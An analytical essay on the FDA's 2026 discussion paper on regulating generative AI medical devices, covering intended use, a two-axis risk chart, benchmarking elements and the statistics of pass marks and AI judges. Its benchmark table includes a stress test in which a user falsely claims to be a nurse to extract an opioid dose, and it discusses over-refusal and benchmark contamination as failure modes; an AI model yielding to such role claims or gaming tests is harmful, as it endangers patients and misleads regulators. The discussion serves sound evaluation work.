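A tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature has a good claim to the decision support exclusion. The FDA accepts software that matches a patient's details to peer-reviewed papers, as long as the doctor can review the basis for its recommendations. The software in the depression example didn't meet this condition because it didn't supply the full study reports or identify which studies best matched the patient. A tool that links to each paper and explains why that paper fits the patient would avoid both faults.

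Two doubts remain about the exclusion. A doctor can read the papers that the tool cites but can't see the ones it overlooked, and the FDA expects the information behind a recommendation not to omit anything material. The guidance also calls for a description of the data relied on, but it's unclear what that covers for a generative tool. It could mean the papers the tool retrieved, which are easy to list, or the foundation model's training data, which the sponsor may never have seen. The exclusion is practical if listing the papers is enough, but if sponsors must describe the training data, most products built on another company's model could fail to qualify.

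Doctors may not have time to review the output of even a well-documented tool. The FDA would accept that a doctor who consults it the evening before a clinic has time for review, but not one who consults it while a stroke patient is on the way to the scanner. The law also requires only that the software be meant to enable review, not that doctors carry it out. In the trial in Pakistan, trained doctors let planted errors through, which suggests that many would not review the output.

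A consumer health chatbot can't use the decision support exclusion, because its user is not a health care professional. Under the FDA's guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Yet MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview, probably because of their intended use. A company that sells a general assistant can say that it is for writing, coding and answering questions, and that users choose on their own to ask it about their symptoms.

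That explanation is less convincing for a chatbot sold specifically for health. The wellness policy could cover advice on sleep or diet, but it could hardly cover advice on whether chest pain needs an ambulance. A disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment wouldn't by itself settle the intended use. This product has the least certain status of the four, and it is the only one that patients use without anyone checking the answers.

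A chatbot that a company offers to patients for advice on insulin doses is a device. The FDA's examples of devices include software that calculates a patient's mealtime dose from carbohydrates, blood glucose and planned activity, and its wellness policy excludes products whose outputs guide medication dosing. Selling the chatbot to doctors instead wouldn't necessarily change its status. It would still be a device if it analyzed readings from a continuous glucose monitor, and if it recommended a single dose, it would need the new enforcement discretion.

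A small change in the advice a product gives can change whether it counts as a medical device. In 2024 Dexcom, a diabetes technology company, added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to turn users' data into personalized wellness recommendations. Dexcom told MedTech Dive that the feature needed no premarket submission. Wellness advice can include taking a walk after dinner but not taking two more units of insulin.

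### When general information becomes treatment advice

The insulin case is clear only because the company declared the purpose. Suppose instead that a man with type 2 diabetes, who injects long-acting insulin every evening, asks a general chatbot what the insulin does, and it gives a textbook explanation. He asks what morning blood sugar people usually aim for, and it gives a range from a published guideline. He then mentions that his own readings have been around 190 all week on 20 units, and the chatbot replies that doctors often raise the dose by two units every three days until the readings come into range. He asks whether that means 22 units tonight, and the chatbot says yes.

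He now has an insulin dose from a product that was not sold for dosing. It is also hard to say when the chatbot began giving treatment advice. Its statement about what doctors often do is accurate general information, but because it comes straight after his own readings, it works as an instruction.

Intended use is a poor test for this conversation because it assumes that the company decides what the software is for, whereas here the user supplied the purpose as he went along. If the FDA looks only at the company's claims, the chatbot isn't a device and nobody reviews its advice on insulin. If the FDA looks at everything users can get the software to produce, nearly every general-purpose language model becomes a medical device. A middle option is to consider which uses the company should have expected and what it did about them, such as whether it advertised health uses, connected the chatbot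 to medical records or blocked questions about doses. Hall Render, a law firm, similarly advises companies to consider realistic outputs and user interactions as well as their own claims. This advice is prudent, but it isn't FDA policy.

Dividing the product into functions works for an app with a food diary on one screen and a dose calculator on another, but it doesn't solve the problem for a chatbot, where both may be in the same text box.

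The FDA treats a conversation's becoming more directive as a reason to rate a device as riskier. Arnold & Porter notes some overlap with the threshold test, because the agency also considers whether users know enough to judge an output, which is similar to the independent-review criterion. But the FDA's paper leaves the decision support policy unchanged, and its risk factors don't exactly match the threshold criteria. A more directive conversation could therefore raise the risk rating of a product already acknowledged to be a device without making any other product a device.

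Singh, Vecchione and colleagues had already raised the difficulty with the FDA in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). They drew on research at the institute Data & Society into how people use chatbots for emotional support, and said this everyday use complicates the traditional notion of intended use.

### Comments on the threshold

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to decide whether each function is a device, taking account of the section 520(o) exclusions, before it rates the function's risk. It also asks the agency to clarify that the use of generative AI, a clinical setting or the presence of safeguards should not decide this by itself. The Chamber is right about the order, since a high risk rating can't turn something that Congress excluded into a device. The request about safeguards also seems fair, because a developer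 that adds a check by a nurse shouldn't thereby concede that its product is a device. But the two steps would still consider many of the same factors, including who the user is, how specific the advice is and whether there is time to check it.

Companies would also need to know why a product falls outside the FDA's oversight. According to Covington, the paper acknowledges that some or all current health uses of generative AI "may not be functions that are the focus of FDA's device regulatory oversight". That phrase could cover both products that aren't devices and devices that the FDA has chosen not to oversee. Companies that make the latter have less security, because the FDA can change its approach by revising a guidance document, while only Congress can repeal a statutory exclusion.

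Others, including Kellie Owens and Luis Gil Abinader, worry more about products that the threshold leaves outside device oversight. Abinader wants oversight of chatbots regardless of how their makers market them. That is hard to fit into the present test, because marketing is a main source of evidence about intended use. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations* reports that experts at the FDA's November 2025 meeting asked more modestly for a clearer framework to distinguish medical devices from wellness products.

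The present test also favors companies that make no health claims for their products. A company that builds a diabetes chatbot, tests it and advertises it for dosing needs FDA authorization, while one whose general chatbot gives the same advice without a health claim may not. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said many companies are keeping to administrative tools and follow-up on established guidelines until the FDA clarifies what it wants, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig."

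The Chamber's request doesn't conflict with these worries in principle, since the FDA could settle device status first and decide that some consumer chatbots are devices. But if the FDA relied mainly on what companies say their products are for, many of the most widely used chatbots wouldn't count as devices, and none of the paper's ideas about testing or monitoring would apply to them.

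## Placing a function on the two-axis risk framework

In its discussion paper, the FDA is considering rating the risk of functions that count as medical devices on a chart with two axes: how independently the function acts, and how much harm could follow if someone relies on a wrong output. The law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati (WSGR) notes in *FDA Introduces a Potential Review Architecture for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the framework rates individual functions. An app that explains cholesterol results and also adjusts insulin doses would therefore have two positions on the chart.

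### The two axes

The horizontal axis shows what the function does. Crowell & Moring lists its four positions:

- non-directive information, which doesn't point the user to a particular action
- action-directing information, which steers the user toward an action that the user still has to take
- taking action under a health care professional's supervision
- taking action fully autonomously

Taking action includes prescribing a drug, starting an order set (a standard bundle of orders for tests and treatments), and assigning a diagnosis. So software that suggests three possible diagnoses to a doctor gives information, while software that enters one of them in the record as the patient's diagnosis takes an action.

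The vertical axis shows the severity of the harm a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. Risk rises from the lower left of the chart to the upper right.

### Six examples

The functions in the table are the FDA's examples, as Crowell & Moring and Innolitics report them. The last column gives the likely medical reasoning.

| Function | Activity | What a wrong output could do |
|---|---|---|
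| Scoring a person's risk of a future cardiovascular event | Non-directive | Leave someone without a preventive drug, though later checks may correct the mistake |
| Advising hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Action-directing | Prolong an itchy rash that usually clears up by itself |
| Advising whether chest pain needs emergency care | Action-directing | Keep someone who is having a heart attack at home |
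| Advising how to adjust basal insulin | Action-directing | Cause dangerously low blood sugar, possibly during sleep |
| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Action-taking | Cause side effects or, rarely, a severe allergic reaction |
| Starting thrombolysis, or clot-dissolving treatment, for a stroke | Action-taking | Cause a fatal bleed in the brain |

Advice about poison ivy and advice about chest pain are the same kind of activity, since the user decides what to do next in both cases. Innolitics places advice about hydrocortisone low on the chart and advice about chest pain and basal insulin high, even though the device only gives information. Basal insulin is long-acting, so a wrong dose keeps lowering blood sugar for many hours. A sponsor can't get a low rating for an insulin adviser by pointing out that patients inject the insulin themselves.

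A function that acts independently doesn't automatically get the highest risk rating either. Crowell & Moring reports that prescribing for confirmed strep poses less risk than starting thrombolysis, even with similar levels of professional supervision. With confirmed strep, a test has already settled the diagnosis, and the usual treatment is a common antibiotic. Thrombolysis dissolves the clots that cause most strokes, but it can be disastrous if the stroke is due to bleeding. Withholding it from a patient who needs it is also harmful, because brain tissue dies within minutes.

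The cardiovascular score is non-directive because it gives a probability without recommending a response. This classification depends partly on the period the score covers. A ten-year risk leaves time for a second opinion, but few people would treat a high risk of a heart attack in the next 24 hours as just information. The FDA's decision support guidance already treats the 24-hour prediction more strictly.

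Some comparisons on the chart depend on how much weight each axis gets. The chest pain adviser, for example, is higher than the strep prescriber but further to the left. The chest pain adviser seems more dangerous, since its mistakes can kill quickly. But the FDA would have to decide how to weigh one axis against the other before it could use the chart to decide how much testing to require.

### What moves a function on the chart

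The FDA describes directiveness as a continuum. According to Hall Render, advice can count as more directive when it is more detailed, more tailored to the user or closer to an instruction, even without words such as "recommend" and "should". For example, an app gives non-directive information if it tells a 58-year-old woman that high cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease. Adding that her own ten-year risk is 18% makes the information more tailored to her, and adding that doctors usually offer a statin at that level points to a treatment. A message to start 20 mg of atorvastatin tonight plainly directs an action, but it's much harder to say at which point the app became directive.

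If the last message added "talk to your doctor," it would still give her the same drug, dose and starting time. If her next appointment is three weeks away, she will probably decide before then. The FDA therefore suggests that such a disclaimer may not make an action-directing output less directive, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce agrees. But the function itself would change if the app sent the dose to her doctor and showed it to her only after the doctor approved it.

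The FDA is also considering whether functions for patients belong higher on the consequences axis because patients may not recognize a wrong output, and it raises similar questions about generalists. For example, people with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking the same dose every day can be fatal. A rheumatologist would probably notice if software wrote "daily" instead of "weekly". A family doctor who rarely starts the drug might miss it, and so might a patient taking it for the first time.

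Even specialists often can't check the results of laboratory tests, measurements and signal processing. According to Crowell & Moring, the FDA is considering placing these functions higher on the consequences axis, even though they only give non-directive information. Without this adjustment, a device that reports only a number could get a low rating even if that number determines what the doctor does next.

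Conversations are harder to place because they can change direction, so a chatbot's first answers are a poor guide to its risk, as the insulin conversation showed. The FDA is considering rating such devices on realistic conversational trajectories, meaning the courses that conversations are likely to take in use. That leaves open which part of a trajectory should count. A rating based on the typical conversation would miss the occasional one that turns into dosing advice, while using the most dangerous reply anyone could extract would put nearly every general medical chatbot near the top. A workable rule might use the most directive point that ordinary users reach with some regularity, but someone would have to set the threshold for how often they must reach it.

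For devices that advise people where to seek care, the FDA would also count harm from advising either too little care or too much. Consumer chatbots have made both errors in tests. If only missed emergencies counted, a device could look safe by sending everyone to hospital. Counting both errors wouldn't move the chest pain adviser, because a missed heart attack already puts it near the top. It makes more difference to a tool for minor complaints, where missing something is usually harmless and the main danger is a needless trip to the emergency department. It should also affect the pass mark in testing, since a sponsor can reduce either error by accepting more of the other.

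### Whether independence can stand in for probability

Lenz compares the framework with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Many companies score the two and multiply the scores, and others look up the pair in a grid. Either way, a common minor harm can rank alongside a rare serious one. Lenz matches the consequences axis to severity and the activity axis to probability. As a device becomes more autonomous, it gets less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm.

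This covers only part of the probability. For an error to cause harm, the device has to make it and nobody must stop it in time:

probability of harm = probability of a wrong output × probability that a wrong output leads to harm

An annex to ISO 14971 splits probability in a similar way. The first factor is the device's measured error rate, which appears on neither axis. Independence affects the second. Suppose an unchecked autonomous device gets 1 prescription in 10,000 wrong, while a supervised device gets 1 in 100 wrong and doctors catch 80% of its errors. For every 10,000 prescriptions, the autonomous device lets one error through and the supervised device lets through 20. Yet the framework places the supervised device further left, where the risk is supposed to be lower.

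Independence is also an imperfect guide to the second factor. In the trial in Pakistan, even doctors with AI training let many planted errors through, so a supervising doctor may stop fewer errors than the chart implies. A pharmacist may still review an "autonomous" prescription and might spot a dangerous dose. A sponsor should have to show how many errors its human check catches before the function gets a lower risk rating for having one. The provider groups in Vaidya's article also have a stake in this, since a rating that gives generous credit for doctors' review would leave doctors to catch more of the errors.

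The FDA still has good reason to leave the error rate out of an initial rating, because it needs the rating to decide how much testing to ask for, and that testing measures the error rate. Its policy for AI in drug development follows this order. Covington says the two-axis framework resembles a risk matrix in the agency's draft guidance on using AI to support regulatory decisions about drugs. In slides about that matrix, the FDA rates the model's influence on a decision separately from the consequence of the decision. It asks for information in proportion to the resulting risk, and then judges whether the model is adequate for its purpose. In one example, an AI model alone determines what kind of monitoring a patient undergoes, and a mistake could lead to a serious reaction and potentially death. Both ratings are high, and neither depends on the model's accuracy.

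IEC 62304, the main international standard for medical device software, takes an even more cautious approach. Manufacturers assigning a safety class under it have long had to assume that the software will fail, because there is no agreed way to estimate how often it will. It is also easy to make a generative device's error rate look better than it is. The dispute over ChatGPT Health showed how much a triage score can depend on the format of the test, and adding error rate as a third axis would reward sponsors who picked an easy format.

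Independence is therefore a fair stand-in for a device's error rate when that rate is unknown, but a poor one once a sponsor has sound test results. Two insulin advisers could have the same position on the chart even if one made ten times as many dangerous errors as the other, and the FDA would need to judge them by those errors.

The adjustments for users also have a problem under ISO 14971. A patient's inability to recognize a wrong output makes harm more likely but no more severe. A mistaken daily dose of methotrexate does the same damage whether a patient or a specialist missed the error. The FDA's idea of moving functions whose users can't recognize errors up the consequences axis would rate them higher, which seems right, but it would mix probability into an axis meant to show severity.

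The mixing makes it easy to count one safeguard twice. In an analysis of Unpacked, a generative AI product from the mental health company Limbic, Innolitics places the product in the supervised action-taking position and says that contraindications and clinician oversight push the consequences toward "Limited". Contraindications, which exclude patients for whom the product is too risky, can reasonably lower the possible severity. But the clinician's oversight has already put the product in the supervised position, so it shouldn't lower the risk a second time. The Chamber wants the consequences axis to reflect the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer, which invites the same double counting.

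A cleaner method would be to rate severity as if the error had reached the patient and count human checks only on the activity axis. Functions for patients or generalists would then move right instead of up. The FDA would have to redefine the activity axis to cover both who takes the action and how likely someone is to catch an error.

### Objections to the framework

The Chamber supports the two-axis structure, calling it "a meaningful conceptual advance", but its main complaint is that neither manufacturers nor FDA reviewers have a consistent basis for placing a device on either axis. Sponsors know that a disclaimer won't lower the rating, but not what makes an output directive. The Chamber wants objective criteria and worked examples from different clinical fields, developed with industry, clinicians and standards organizations.

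The complaint is justified, because two companies could sell the same statin app and, in good faith, place it at different points on the chart. Innolitics tells sponsors that their intended-use statements now have to specify how independently a function acts and how harmful a wrong answer could be. A discussion paper can't require that, and without criteria each company would defend its own reading of the chart.

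The Chamber also fears sharp jumps in the burden on companies. If one position required tests on stored records and the next required a clinical trial, a sponsor might delete a useful sentence about statins to avoid the trial. Patients would get a less helpful app that was hardly safer. The Chamber wants requirements to rise in proportion to risk and to take account of safeguards and performance evidence.

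This warning applies to a later policy, since the paper attaches no requirements to any position. It also conflicts somewhat with the request for objective criteria, because a clearer line between non-directive and action-directing outputs would give companies more to gain by staying just short of it. Worked examples would probably help more than a strict definition. The FDA could publish several versions of the same output, as with the statin messages, and say how much more evidence it would want for each.

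The Chamber's objection to presuming that functions for patients are riskier is stronger on the activity axis than on the consequences axis. The Chamber asks the FDA to follow the actual path from output to clinical action, including how urgent the situation is. For example, if a patient takes a symptom summary to an appointment, a doctor sees it before anyone acts on it. Patients can also be the more expert users. Someone who has managed type 1 diabetes for 30 years may spot a wrong insulin dose faster than a hospital doctor from another specialty. But a sponsor usually can't limit its users to expert patients, so it seems reasonable to start with the higher rating and let the sponsor show that its intended users can recognize the errors that matter.

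Covington says it is also unclear how the chart relates to Classes I to III, or how much scrutiny the FDA would apply in each region. The agency says the amount of evidence could rise with risk, but the paper doesn't specify which tests particular functions would need. In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group that includes the FDA, went further with a grid that assigned medical software to one of four categories based on the significance of its information and the seriousness of the patient's condition.

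The Chamber doesn't want a similar link between the new chart and the legal classes. It argues that a risk rating can inform risk management and evidence, but that the law determines a device's class, whether it has a predicate and which route it takes to market. Software that automatically adjusts insulin delivery supports this view. It would sit near the upper right of the chart, yet in 2019 the FDA put one such type in Class II. The legal test is whether special controls can give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and the FDA decided that they could for that software. A rule that assigned everything in the upper right to Class III would have overridden that judgment.

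WSGR likewise says that the chart, by design, doesn't establish device status, class or binding evidence requirements. But the firm thinks the chart probably shows how the FDA is thinking about classification and about which products it might leave alone. If so, companies may start to treat the chart as an informal classification system before the FDA has explained how to place a product on it.

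## Benchmarking a device before it reaches patients

A device's position on the risk chart could determine how much its sponsor has to prove. The FDA is considering a process for gathering that proof that somewhat resembles how the medical profession examines doctors. The sponsor would first put the device through a large set of tests away from patients, which the agency calls benchmarking, and then check it under clinical conditions. WSGR says the FDA uses "benchmark" to mean a well-defined, published and reusable test or dataset that measures performance at one point in time. Sponsors could also write tests for their own device.

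### The comparison with doctors

The FDA hopes that devices with too many possible inputs to test can be evaluated in a similar way to doctors. Doctors take exams that sample what they should know, treat patients under supervision for several years, and then get a license that they have to renew. According to Innolitics, the discussion paper cites three articles that compare evaluating devices to training and licensing doctors, and all three would go further than the FDA.

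The first is by Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that they would have generative AI take traditional certification exams, work under expert clinicians as residents do, and recertify over time. They would treat it "as a novel form of intelligence, not a traditional medical device". Either the FDA or a new public-private board could certify these systems and withdraw certification. Patel ran the FDA's digital health center before joining Google, which develops foundation models and so has an interest in how strictly device law applies to them.

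*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, proposes licensing AI that makes decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman explained the plan to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would first have to match or beat the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination and any relevant board exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. After that, it would get a license for a defined scope, perhaps taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing alone. The license would need renewal every year or two. Congress would have to create a new federal office to run the scheme.

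The third article, *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (Freyer et al., 2025), is about AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy. Freyer and colleagues argue that regulators should move beyond rules written for devices that don't change. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Agents*, one long-term option is to give agents structured training and grant them autonomy only after they have performed safely.

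In the FDA's version, the agency would still evaluate one product for one intended use, as it does now. There would be no license, residency or new federal office. Eglovitch quotes the agency as saying human credentialing inspired the approach only "at a high level".

A good exam score is weaker evidence of competence for a device than for a person. Exams work for people partly because examiners can assume background competence. A student who can explain diabetic ketoacidosis has also spent years around sick people, and will probably recognize it in a vomiting patient. Software may lack that background. In the triage test, for instance, ChatGPT Health recognized textbook emergencies but underestimated some cases of ketoacidosis. Examiners therefore have to test devices for things nobody would test in a doctor, such as whether typing errors change the advice.

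A device can also repeat the same mistake with everyone who uses it, whereas a doctor with a blind spot harms only her own patients. And a residency depends on supervisors with enough time. Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, told Craven that she welcomed the shift toward clinician-style oversight but thought it unrealistic to ask clinicians who are "already burnt-out and stretched thin" to audit every output. In an editorial on a similar licensing proposal, Rittenberg and Perlis (2025) call licensing more flexible than the current process but are not sure the necessary expertise in medical AI will be available.

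In one respect, though, a device is much easier to examine than a doctor. It can work through 10,000 cases overnight and then repeat one of them 50 times, so the FDA could reasonably expect devices to take a far more thorough exam than doctors do.

### The ten elements

The paper lists ten elements that a benchmark might cover, and a sponsor would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk. The elements in the table come from Innolitics' account of the paper, and the tests are examples.

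| Group | Element | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies and escalating | A simulated patient mentions indigestion, then sweating, then an aching jaw. Count the messages before the device advises calling an ambulance. |
| Safety | Staying in scope | Someone using an asthma device claims to be a nurse and presses it for an opioid dose. |
| Safety | Calibration | Ask about a treatment on which current guidelines disagree. The device should admit the uncertainty or refer the user to a clinician. |
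| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Ask which antibiotic suits a pregnant woman with a urinary infection and a penicillin allergy. |
| Clinical proficiency | Information gathering | The patient says only "I'm tired all the time." Check what the device asks before it suggests a cause. |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantitative analysis | Ask for a dose, giving the weight in pounds and a potassium level of 45 instead of 4.5. The device should convert the weight and question the potassium. |
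| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Have the device explain a biopsy result to someone who reads poorly, then ask that person what happens next. |
| Generalizability | Robustness | Repeat one case 20 times, reorder the symptoms, then put it at the end of a long conversation. |
| Generalizability | Subgroup performance | Present the same cases in several dialects and accents and compare the error rates. |
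| Agentic | Agentic skill | Make the booking tool fail while the device arranges an urgent scan. The device should notice and alert someone. |

Some elements need to be tested for two opposite failures. A device that refuses every question never goes outside its scope, so under the paper's proposal over-refusal would count as a failure, as needless referrals do. The tester of the asthma device would have to ask many ordinary asthma questions as well as the one about opioids.

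Calibration is easy to measure when a device reports its confidence as a number. If it gives 200 answers at 90% confidence each, about 180 should be right, and if only 150 are, it is overconfident. But most chatbots express confidence in phrases such as "this is almost certainly viral", so the tester has to decide in advance what probability "almost certainly" represents.

Each element also needs its own pass mark. If a sponsor could average the ten scores, a device with a pleasant manner might pass despite missing emergencies.

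According to the FDA's summary of a 2024 meeting, its advisory committee suggested a somewhat different list that included repeatability, the severity of errors, stress tests and hallucination rates. None of the ten elements specifically covers hallucination. A sponsor could presumably count invented facts under clinical knowledge or calibration, but a separate hallucination rate would be more useful, since a user is unlikely to spot a convincing invention.

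### Why test the finished device

Under the approach the FDA is considering, the sponsor would test the device as people will use it. Results for the foundation model alone wouldn't be enough. WSGR explains that a device's performance also depends on its prompts, the documents it retrieves, its guardrails, its user interface and how it fits into clinical work.

These parts can make a device safer than its model. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* describes how Limbic's Unpacked works. One layer of software checks each patient message and builds a restricted prompt for the model, and another checks the draft reply before the patient hears it. A supervising clinician gets safety alerts at the same time. The model is replaceable. Testing the model alone would miss both layers and might fail a product that is safe in use.

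The parts around the model can also cause failures. Suppose the model on its own would correctly answer that children shouldn't normally take aspirin, but the device retrieves a leaflet written for adults and instructs the model to rely on it. Or suppose the model writes a good answer with a warning in its last paragraph, and the phone app cuts the warning off. In both cases the model might pass a test that the device would fail.

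The disadvantage is the added cost, because ten companies that build on the same model would each have to test their own product instead of simply citing the model's scores. The FDA's 2024 advisers also saw that sponsors might struggle to supply test information when another company owns the model. Testing the finished device avoids some of that difficulty, because a sponsor can measure how its own product behaves without knowing how the model works inside.

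### Rules for a fair test

According to Hall Render, sponsors would choose the scope of testing, methods, scoring rubrics, expert adjudicators and acceptance criteria in advance. Adjudicators decide whether an answer is right, and acceptance criteria are pass marks. Choosing these in advance matters because a sponsor that sets the pass mark after seeing the results can always pass. For example, if a device catches 94% of emergencies, the sponsor could decide that 93% is a sensible threshold.

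A rubric lists what adjudicators should look for in a good answer. For the patient with indigestion and an aching jaw, it might add points for advising an ambulance and deduct them for suggesting an antacid first. The FDA is considering rubrics that follow clinical guidelines or have been validated by experts. One simple check is to have two doctors grade the same 100 answers separately. If they often disagree, the rubric is too vague to support a pass mark.

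Even with a good rubric, someone still has to decide how high to set the pass mark. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the paper's suggestion that a device might have to match a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". Lenz's complaint that the paper doesn't discuss design inputs also applies here, because companies derive their pass marks from those inputs. She also thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which the quality rules already require. If she is right, companies could end up documenting the same tests twice under different names.

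The adjudicators would have to be independent of both the sponsor and the foundation model's developer. The FDA writes that those expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Innolitics, which builds AI judges for clients, takes this to mean that an AI judge is admissible if it is independent and qualified. The FDA's wording shows that it is open to the idea, but a discussion paper can't make any kind of evidence admissible.

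Dr. Badano, an FDA scientist, compared the methods at the agency's 2024 advisory meeting. According to the minutes, Badano said that standardized tests allow large comparisons but that developers may fit their models too closely to the test data. Expert graders are adaptable but expensive and subjective. AI graders need careful oversight to avoid leakage between models. For instance, if the device and its grader use the same foundation model, and that model has learned a wrong dose, the grader may mark the dose as correct.

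Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering whether independent third parties could support benchmarking, maintain datasets, run parts of the assessment or supply the clinical adjudicators. WSGR says the paper mentions two existing programs as possible parallels. In one, accredited laboratories test devices against standards the FDA recognizes. In the other, the agency qualifies tools that any sponsor can use to evaluate a device. Neither program currently assesses generative AI in this way. Sponsors might pay the testers, in which case the FDA would have to make sure that testers didn't compete for business by being lenient.

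### What public benchmarks can show

Innolitics points out that a shared test would let reviewers compare scores across submissions, which they can't do if each company writes its own. But the paper identifies three weaknesses of public benchmarks: contamination, saturation and lack of representativeness.

Contamination happens when the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. The device may then recall an answer that it couldn't have worked out. A sponsor using another company's model often can't check for this directly, because it hasn't seen the training data. But it can change the names and numbers in the questions and see whether the score falls, or use new questions written after the model's training ended. The FDA's definition of a benchmark makes the problem worse, since developers can train on any test that is published and reusable. A private test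 held by a third party would stay useful longer, though sponsors who could take it repeatedly would gradually learn how to score well on it.

A test is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates good devices from better ones. MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, is nearly saturated. Google's Flan-PaLM model scored 67.6% on it in 2022, and its Med-Gemini scored 91.1% in 2024. Doctors who reviewed the questions for Google judged 7.4% of them unfit for testing, for reasons such as missing information or a wrong answer in the key. A score well above 93% may therefore be partly due to luck or to memorizing the key. An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the licensing exam itself by 2023, so the written exams in Bergman's plan would now screen out few leading models.

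*HealthBench* (Arora et al., 2025), which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests something closer to what a health chatbot does. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 doctors helped write its 48,562 grading criteria. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to ten points, and an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, decides which ones an answer meets. At release, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and its older GPT-4o scored 32%. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, no model at first scored above 32%, but GPT-5 reached 46% three months later. Several generations of models have followed, so these figures are better evidence of how fast scores rise than of what current models can do.

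A HealthBench score would be a poor pass mark for a device. The criteria also cover completeness and style, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 40% of answers were unsafe. A high average could also hide a few dangerous answers. The benchmark grades one reply to a prewritten conversation, so it can give credit for a good follow-up question but can't show what the device does with the answer. GPT-4.1 also wouldn't be an independent grader of a device built on an OpenAI model.

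*First, Do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) measured harm more directly by testing 31 models on 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. The worst model risked severe harm in 22% of cases, and 77% of the errors were omissions, such as failing to order a necessary test. The safety scores correlated only moderately (about 0.6) with scores on existing AI and medical knowledge benchmarks, so differences in the older scores account for less than half of the differences in safety. This supports the FDA's idea of testing safety separately from knowledge.

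Real cases are hard to collect in large numbers, so the FDA is also considering synthetic data and simulated patients, which it calls "virtual patient avatars". It asks how sponsors should account for the ways these differ from real patients. An avatar may describe its symptoms in order and answer every question, whereas real patients often leave things out, as the participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment did. This is one reason a device can score well on a benchmark but perform poorly in real use.

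### No missed emergencies in 300 cases

A triage device that recognizes all 300 emergencies in a sponsor's test could still miss about 1 emergency in 100.

If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 independent cases is (1 − *p*)^300. For a miss rate of 1%, that is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so a sponsor that sees no misses can be roughly 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. But a device with a miss rate of 0.5% would show no misses 22% of the time, so the same result is only weak evidence that the true rate is below 0.5%.

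Only emergencies count in this calculation. If the sponsor ran 300 conversations and 30 were emergencies, a perfect result would rule out only miss rates above about 9.5%. The limit would be the same if the sponsor wrote 30 emergencies and reworded each one ten times, assuming the device treats every wording alike. Subgroups have the same problem. If 300 emergencies are divided equally among six dialects, each dialect has only 50, so a perfect result for one dialect would rule out only miss rates above 5.8%.

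If the device misses one emergency, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and the sponsor would have needed 473 cases to claim a miss rate below 1%. If the sponsor then corrects the fault and runs the same 300 cases again, a clean result is much weaker evidence, because the sponsor has now adjusted the device to fit the test. The sponsor would need new cases, and should state that requirement in the plan it writes before testing.

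### Correcting an AI judge

Larger tests need more grading, which is the main reason for using AI judges. But when errors are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can give a misleading error rate.

Suppose 200 of a device's 10,000 answers, or 2%, contain a serious error. The judge has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 180 of the 200. Its specificity is 95%, so it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 good answers, or 490. In total it reports 670 errors, a rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. If the maximum allowed error rate were 5%, the device would fail when it should pass.

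A formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect disease tests corrects the figure:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.017 ÷ 0.85, which gives 2%.

The correction works only if the sponsor knows the judge's accuracy very precisely. The same 6.7% would correspond to a true rate of 0.8% if the judge's specificity were really 94%, and 3.1% if it were 96%.

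Innolitics suggests that a sponsor could have people annotate 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and train an AI judge to grade the rest. If all 1,000 expert gradings were used to measure the judge's accuracy, chance variation in the measured specificity alone would leave the corrected error rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 3.5%. The sensitivity estimate would add more uncertainty because it would depend on only about 20 errors. The experts' gradings alone, with 20 errors in 1,000 answers, would give a narrower range of about 1.3% to 3.1%, so the judge's grades on the other 9,000 answers would add very little when used this way.

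The judge is more useful for finding errors than for counting them. Experts could read the 670 flagged answers instead of all 10,000 and find 180 of the 200 real errors. They would also have to read a sample of the unflagged answers to estimate how many errors the judge had missed.

Innolitics also proposed to the FDA in 2024 that engineers and radiologists audit an AI judge, with an acceptance rate above 95%. If that means they must agree with more than 95% of the judge's verdicts, the audit is a weak check when errors are rare. The judge in the example agrees with the experts on 94.9% of answers and would narrowly fail, while a judge that approved every answer would agree on 98% and pass. The FDA would learn more from separate figures for sensitivity and specificity.

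Using several judges may help. Innolitics had three AI judges vote on each answer in its own benchmark of regulatory questions. If three judges like the one in the example made mistakes independently, a majority vote would put the error rate at 2.7% instead of 6.7%. But models trained on similar data probably share many mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

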